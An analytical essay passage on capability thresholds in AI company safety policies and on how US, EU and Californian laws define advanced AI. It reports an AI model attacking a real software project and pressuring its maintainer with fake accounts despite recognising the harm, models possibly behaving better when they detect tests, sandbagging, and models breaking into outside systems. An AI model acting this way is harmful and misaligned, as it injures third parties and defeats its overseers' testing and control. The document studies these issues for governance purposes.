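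The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a ratio of only 4. The trial could cast doubt on the model's safety, but that ratio was too low to show that the model was as dangerous as the upper mark required.

Other tests gave conflicting results. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 over three days thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages. Given five attempts, it scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic would treat as a sign that it had reached the threshold. It scored 72% on another, which was inconclusive. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 knowledge questions, below the mark of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Every participant in the uplift trial also made critical mistakes.

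Anthropic turned on the Level 3 safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 without them.

Building a weapon takes more than a written plan, and Anthropic acknowledged that its trial left out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024 it had run a small laboratory experiment in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but the people without it did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement, and eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even so, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for such trials at seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one.

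### After the threshold

Anthropic now assumes that several of its models can give the kind of help described in its lower threshold, so its tests focus on the higher one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the scarce experts. But it criticizes the company for relying on possibly fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, while the reviewers estimate that its human competitors had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic let outside organizations examine the model for some other risks before release, but disclosed no outside examination for this one.

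When a model reaches a threshold, the company must also decide how strict the safeguards should be. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because the filters had stopped too much harmless work. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that the company kept its restrictions on fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom, to illustrate the difficulty of separating the two purposes.

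When misuse is rare, filters can hardly avoid blocking many harmless questions. Suppose that 10 out of every million biology questions are malicious, and a filter catches 9 of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless questions for every 9 malicious ones. A company might accept that error rate for a few dangerous topics but not for all of biology.

Companies also have to apply the safeguards they promise. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological-weapons filters had been missing from contractors' traffic for eleven months, covering 133 million exchanges. The company had already identified the danger and promised filters.

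### Three things a threshold can miss

Biorisk tests often become too easy for models before anyone knows whether the models could help someone make a weapon. On one virology test that Anthropic used, human experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that score, so Anthropic learned little when Opus 4 beat it too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests in this area have also become too easy. A low score on such a test was good evidence that a model could not help much, but a high score doesn't show that it can, because making a weapon is much harder than answering questions about one.

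A company can then end up answering "cannot rule out" for every new model. That is safe as long as the company responds with strong safeguards, but it makes the next threshold harder to judge. In its August report, Anthropic wrote of an unreleased model that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in capability, which made it less confident in its assessment (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In February, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but only by relying on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

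Companies also have little reason to test systematically for abilities that are not on their lists. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, including that the risk must be measurable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Less understood abilities, such as an AI copying itself without human help or deliberately doing badly on tests, are only research categories.

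Persuasion is no longer on either list. In the first version of OpenAI's framework, a model reached the Critical level if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" against their natural interest. OpenAI later decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought it should at least have remained a research category. Krakovna originally argued that manipulation was a central danger of advanced AI, yet a model could now become far better at it without reaching any of OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company does restrict its models' cyber abilities.

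The remaining weakness of capability thresholds is that they measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. In July 2026 Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

AISI's October report on the incident describes a replay of the scenario in which researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such conduct, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so it attacked despite being able to recognize the harm. Testers had to put the model in the situation to learn whether it would attack, because a capability test would have shown only that it could, and an interview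 about its values might have suggested that it wouldn't.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. This limits even that method, because the drop in attacks may reflect better behavior in general or only in situations that look like tests.

Anthropic's policy does try to address propensity. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage. A developer can argue that weak models are incapable of serious sabotage, but for stronger models it has to add evidence that they are closely monitored or not inclined to deceive people. It is harder to show that a model is not inclined to deceive, because a model capable of sabotage may also be able to behave well during the tests.

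### Why have thresholds at all

A threshold commits a company to a response before it has a finished product to sell. OpenAI's slower release of GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in the model, and announced this within a day. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI might have been cautious without a written policy, but the policy gave employees and critics a standard to cite if it wasn't.

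Companies can rewrite their commitments. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that Level 3 security had to withstand, arguing that the relevant dangers did not depend much on employees stealing the model. A critical post from that time was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

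These policies are voluntary, so companies follow them mainly to protect their reputations. Public versions and change logs let anyone compare a company's new commitments with its old ones, which makes the commitments much harder to abandon than an unwritten intention to be careful.

Outsiders can also check a threshold decision, at least in part. METR (2026) used some unpublished Anthropic material to review the company's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and decided that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had only public evidence, but still found specific faults in the testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. None of this gives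 outsiders the power to stop a release, though it does make a weak argument more embarrassing for the company.

A capability threshold doesn't require anyone to agree about intelligence. In the Opus 4 trial, the graders could compare the plans without deciding whether Claude understood biology or was close to AGI.

### Would a general trigger catch the rest?

A company could also set a threshold for general capability, so that a very capable model would trigger extra precautions even if nobody had named a specific danger. Anthropic has tried versions of this. Its October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, or after six months of other improvements. These general triggers applied to testing, while the safeguards still depended on what the tests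 found.

The current policy uses a general measure more directly. It calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and this can happen in two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities as a whole are improving at twice the normal rate, probably in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

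To apply the second test, Anthropic needs a measure of AI capabilities as a whole, so it must again choose which tasks to include and how to weight them. Doubling the rate of progress is also a stronger condition than it may sound. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold, because two years of progress would happen in one.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, when it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The plausible range of METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, was too wide to determine whether the rate had doubled.

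Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a highly capable model's full risk report if the public version omits important parts. A trigger based on general capability works well here because a reviewer can look for dangers that the company forgot to list. It is less useful for choosing safeguards, because a filter has to block something in particular, and knowing that a model is very capable isn't enough to decide what to block. A small model that specialized in biology might also be dangerous without reaching the general threshold.

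A general trigger would also fail to account for a model's propensity to act harmfully. In AISI's replays, the newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, so a rule based on the assumption that danger rises with overall ability would have wrongly ranked them as more dangerous on the behavior AISI observed.

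## How laws define the AI they regulate

The wording of a definition matters more in a law than in a company's own threshold, which the company can rewrite if it proves awkward. A law also binds developers who never agreed to it, and a court may have to decide whether it covers a particular system. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI that lawmakers could choose from.

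Three texts show the main ways to define which AI a law covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, relies mainly on a system's general level of ability. The European Union's AI Act uses the breadth of a system's abilities and the computing power used to train it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lists particular catastrophes and sets its own computing threshold.

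### Matching people "across a broad range"

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on September 23. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

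Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, give a definition with two parts. A system is superintelligent if it meets either of them:

- Its abilities equal or surpass human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they would.
- It could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

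Other descriptions of the first part set a higher bar. A press release issued the same day by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text of the bill as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. An AI exactly as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and physicist might match people across a broad range of tasks without beating them at most. That AI would be illegal if the law covered systems that match people, but not if it covered only systems that beat them.

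None of these versions specifies which people to compare the system with, or which tasks to count. The bill, whose penalties include prison, is therefore subject to the same disputes as the meaning of AGI. Everyday usage won't settle them either. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, in the week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

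Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a similar British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills of this type rarely become law.

### Traits that current models already have

The American bill does not stop at superintelligence. It also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these. They include:

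- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The press release also mentions "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous ability that the ban would cover.

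In November 2026 Del Schlangen objected in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the list covers AI already in use. A system with any one of the listed traits is illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that built it. The sponsors had said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier. By the sponsors' description, then, the leading companies' current models would be illegal.

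Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have answered the complaint that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

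Yampolskiy is right that laws generally leave some cases for experts to decide. Drug regulators, for example, decide whether a medicine is safe and effective. But his reply does not answer Schlangen's objection, which concerns systems that seem to fall well within the bill's definition. Experts do not need to interpret "automate" if the bill's sponsors have already said that current models do it.

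Sanders and Casar might accept that conclusion, since they offered these abilities as reasons for the bill. Under their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after altering it. Removing a model's skill at hacking could be difficult if it comes from the same knowledge as its skill at programming. A voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence would probably not expect it to cover a product that millions of people use at work.

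Relying on experts has also become harder in American law. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court then abolished the rule, and the Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* discusses the possible consequences. If the new department decided that "a broad range" meant 60% of office tasks, a court could now substitute its own reading. Congress can still give an agency explicit authority to define a term, so a bill that depends on expert judgment should grant that authority plainly.

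Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and researchers could reasonably fear that standard if they can't tell what the law prohibits. But if the penalties applied only to intentional violations, a developer could avoid prosecution by never testing for the listed traits.

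Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

### Breadth, then a number

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, not on a comparison with people, so it includes a model that is mediocre at many tasks but excludes one that excels only in a narrow specialty.

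Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, such as documenting how they built the models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has stricter duties, including testing for serious risks and reducing them. The Act puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

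That standard is relative, which makes it an odd way to identify danger. Suppose one of the world's best models can help someone make a virus. After competitors release much better models, it may no longer match the most advanced ones, but it can still help someone make a virus.

Article 51 supplies a fixed point. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

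training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. With 17 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although users would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

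The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter group, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the number of users and the tools the model has access to.

### Why legislators count operations

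Legislators would rather measure capability directly, but they want to know which models need attention before testing is finished. Computing power can be used for this because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The amount also doesn't depend on which questions a tester chose, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on tests.

Computing power is a reasonable stand-in for capability because models generally improve as developers use more of it. It also costs money, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small firms. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million.

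A fixed threshold can become both too lenient and too strict as the relationship between computing power and performance weakens over time. Suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to reach the same performance. After three years, a model that would once have needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs only 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the presumption no longer applies to it. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models that are far from the best will exceed the threshold.

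Computing power is also an imperfect measure of capability at any one time. A small model can learn from the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation, and so acquire some of its ability with relatively little computation. The AI Act's preamble addresses part of this problem by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data. Training figures also leave out whatever happens during use. As in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, a larger token budget can let a model finish a task it would otherwise fail, without any change to its training.

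*The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome* recommends modeling AI law on nuclear agreements. Those agreements use measurable quantities instead of prohibiting "whatever weapons might end humanity", so inspectors can check compliance without predicting a war. Examples include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

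The comparison with uranium supports precise thresholds, but the explosive potential of a kilogram of uranium stays the same, while each training operation produces more capability as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training. The paper presents the treaty as technically workable if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that advances in capabilities or development methods could make it less effective.

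### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 also begins with breadth and computing power. It applies to a "frontier model", meaning one that is trained on broad data using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, designed for general use, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The computing threshold is ten times the European one. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so that model falls above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

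The law then defines "catastrophic risk" by outcome. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
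- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Breadth and computing power, not these harms, determine which models the law covers. The list of harms is a guide to what developers should look for. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a plan for assessing and managing these risks. Before it releases a new frontier model, it also has to report how it has applied the plan.

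Numbers and lists make the law more concrete but leave gaps. If an AI system stole $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but perhaps no single incident would reach $1 billion. The list also omits large-scale political manipulation.

A law that defines incidents by the harm they cause can also fail to cover a loss of control that hurts nobody. Frontier developers in California must report "critical safety incidents", and one category is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the breach would have fitted that category only if somebody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

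Europe's duty to report serious incidents has a similar problem. The duty depends on one definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and the institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. Officials who want warnings should therefore require reports of dangerous behavior as well as of the damage it caused.

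### Four systems under three laws

The definitions give different results for the same four systems. The European column covers only the Act's rules on general-purpose models. (Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses, such as hiring, whatever kind of model is involved.)

| System | US superintelligence bill | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
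| Specialized protein-design model | Covered if it can help design a weapon | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Current frontier chatbot | Covered, by the sponsors' own account | Covered, with the stricter duties | Almost certainly covered |
| Small language model that does well with tools | Covered if the whole system has a listed trait | Probably covered, with the stricter duties only if the Commission decides so | Not covered |

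The chess engine is the easiest case. It beats every human player, but only at chess, so it lacks the breadth that all three definitions of advanced AI require. It also doesn't clearly have any of the listed traits.

The protein-design model is more troubling. It might help a trained biologist design a toxin, which is close to the first harm listed in California's SB 53. But that law applies only to broad models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a specialized model is unlikely to meet either condition. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, was trained with about 10<sup>24</sup>. The European definition probably excludes the protein-design model too, unless a court decided that many different protein tasks were a wide enough range. Although nobody would call the model superintelligent, the superintelligence bill could cover it because one of the bill's listed traits is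 help with weapons.

A frontier chatbot such as Claude Fable 5.2 has the breadth that the European and Californian laws require. Companies seldom publish their training figures, but the best current models are almost certainly above both computing thresholds. The American bill covers a model that has any one of the listed traits, so no one would need to settle whether such a chatbot matches human performance across a broad range, which people could argue about for years.

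Whether a law covers a small model with a good harness can depend on whether it regulates models or systems. The European and Californian definitions start from a *model*, while the American one refers to a *system*, which could include the harness. One entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest used a good harness to get impressive results from a model that runs on a single graphics processor. If someone built equally good tools for hacking, SB 53 would still not apply to a model below its threshold. The Commission could consider the model's tools, but would first have to notice the model. The American bill also covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to be superintelligent, so an unmodified model might count if a suitable harness were easy to add, and its developer could then be liable for tools that other people had not yet written.

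### Choosing which mistakes to make

A computing threshold gives developers the most certainty, since they can calculate before training whether a model will cross it and budget for the legal duties. The American bill's general definition gives them the least, because they might not learn whether their system's tasks cover a broad range until a jury decides.

The harsher a law's penalties, the clearer its definitions need to be. A company that wrongly assumes SB 53 applies to it writes some unnecessary documents. If it wrongly assumes the superintelligence ban does not apply, it could lose its right to exist under the bill's "corporate death penalty", and its managers could go to prison. An imprecise phrase such as "expert-level assistance" is therefore less of a problem in California's law than "a broad range" is in the federal bill.

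A general definition covers unforeseen dangers better than a list does. An AI that disempowered people by an unlisted method would still meet the second part of the American definition, but SB 53 would not cover a large-scale harm that didn't involve weapons, cyberattacks, the listed crimes or loss of control. The European law falls between the two. Its computing threshold applies regardless of what a model can do, and the developer must then look for risks at a European scale without being limited to a closed list of catastrophes.

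Developers can try to avoid regulation under any definition of AI. If a law sets a computing threshold, a developer can stay slightly below it, use distillation, or use more computing after release. Developers can also work around lists of characteristics. In 1994 Congress banned certain semiautomatic rifles, partly by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers removed those features and went on selling very similar guns. An AI company could likewise train a model to refuse a hacking test without removing its ability to hack. A general definition is harder to avoid in this way, but a company can dispute what it means.

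Someone also has to keep the definition up to date. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* describes a common dilemma for lawmakers. Acting too early may discourage discovery, but waiting may let the technology cause harm and enrich people who can then capture the regulators. A threshold that officials can adjust makes early action less risky.

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10<sup>25</sup> figure without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. A treaty would normally be even slower to amend, because several governments would have to agree. General phrases need less revision, but their meaning can shift without a vote as courts interpret them and as people's idea of human-level performance changes.

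### What an inspector would test

If Congress passes the superintelligence bill, inspectors from the new department will have to apply the first part of the definition by running a capability evaluation, because they can't measure superintelligence directly. They will have to choose a set of tasks, decide which people to compare the system with, and set a standard of success. The usual questions about harnesses, budgets and effort will also apply.

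The second part is even harder to test directly, since nobody can let a system try to overthrow the government. The inspector would have to test for abilities that such a plan would need, such as breaking into networks, deceiving people and avoiding shutdown. The sponsors list much the same abilities as precursors or dangerous capabilities. Without tests for them, the ban on superintelligence would be very difficult to enforce in time.

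Other parts of the bill also depend on measurable properties. Its immediate pause applies to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Stan, and companies that build or sell such systems would later need a charter from the department. The department would monitor frontier systems for "dangerous capabilities". Officials would mostly count operations or test for particular abilities, although the bill's title refers to superintelligence.

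Replacing "superintelligence" with a list of capabilities still leaves the bill imprecise. If the deception trait is as broad as Roll Call describes, it could cover a poker program, which has to bluff. "Modify its own functions" might describe an agent that rewrites its instructions after a mistake. Each trait needs a specific task and a level of performance to separate these systems from the dangers the sponsors have in mind. For example, a rule could cover systems that break into well-protected networks without human guidance in at least one in ten attempts, with the conditions and budget specified. Officials would have to revise such a rule often and might set the level wrong, but a developer could test a model against it.

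In November 2026, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican support. The new bill would target one ability instead of a general level of intelligence. But as Reason points out, his original bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A new bill would have to specify how much of the research AI may do, how officials would measure its contribution, and whether the limit applies to a model that could do the work or only to a company that lets a model do it.
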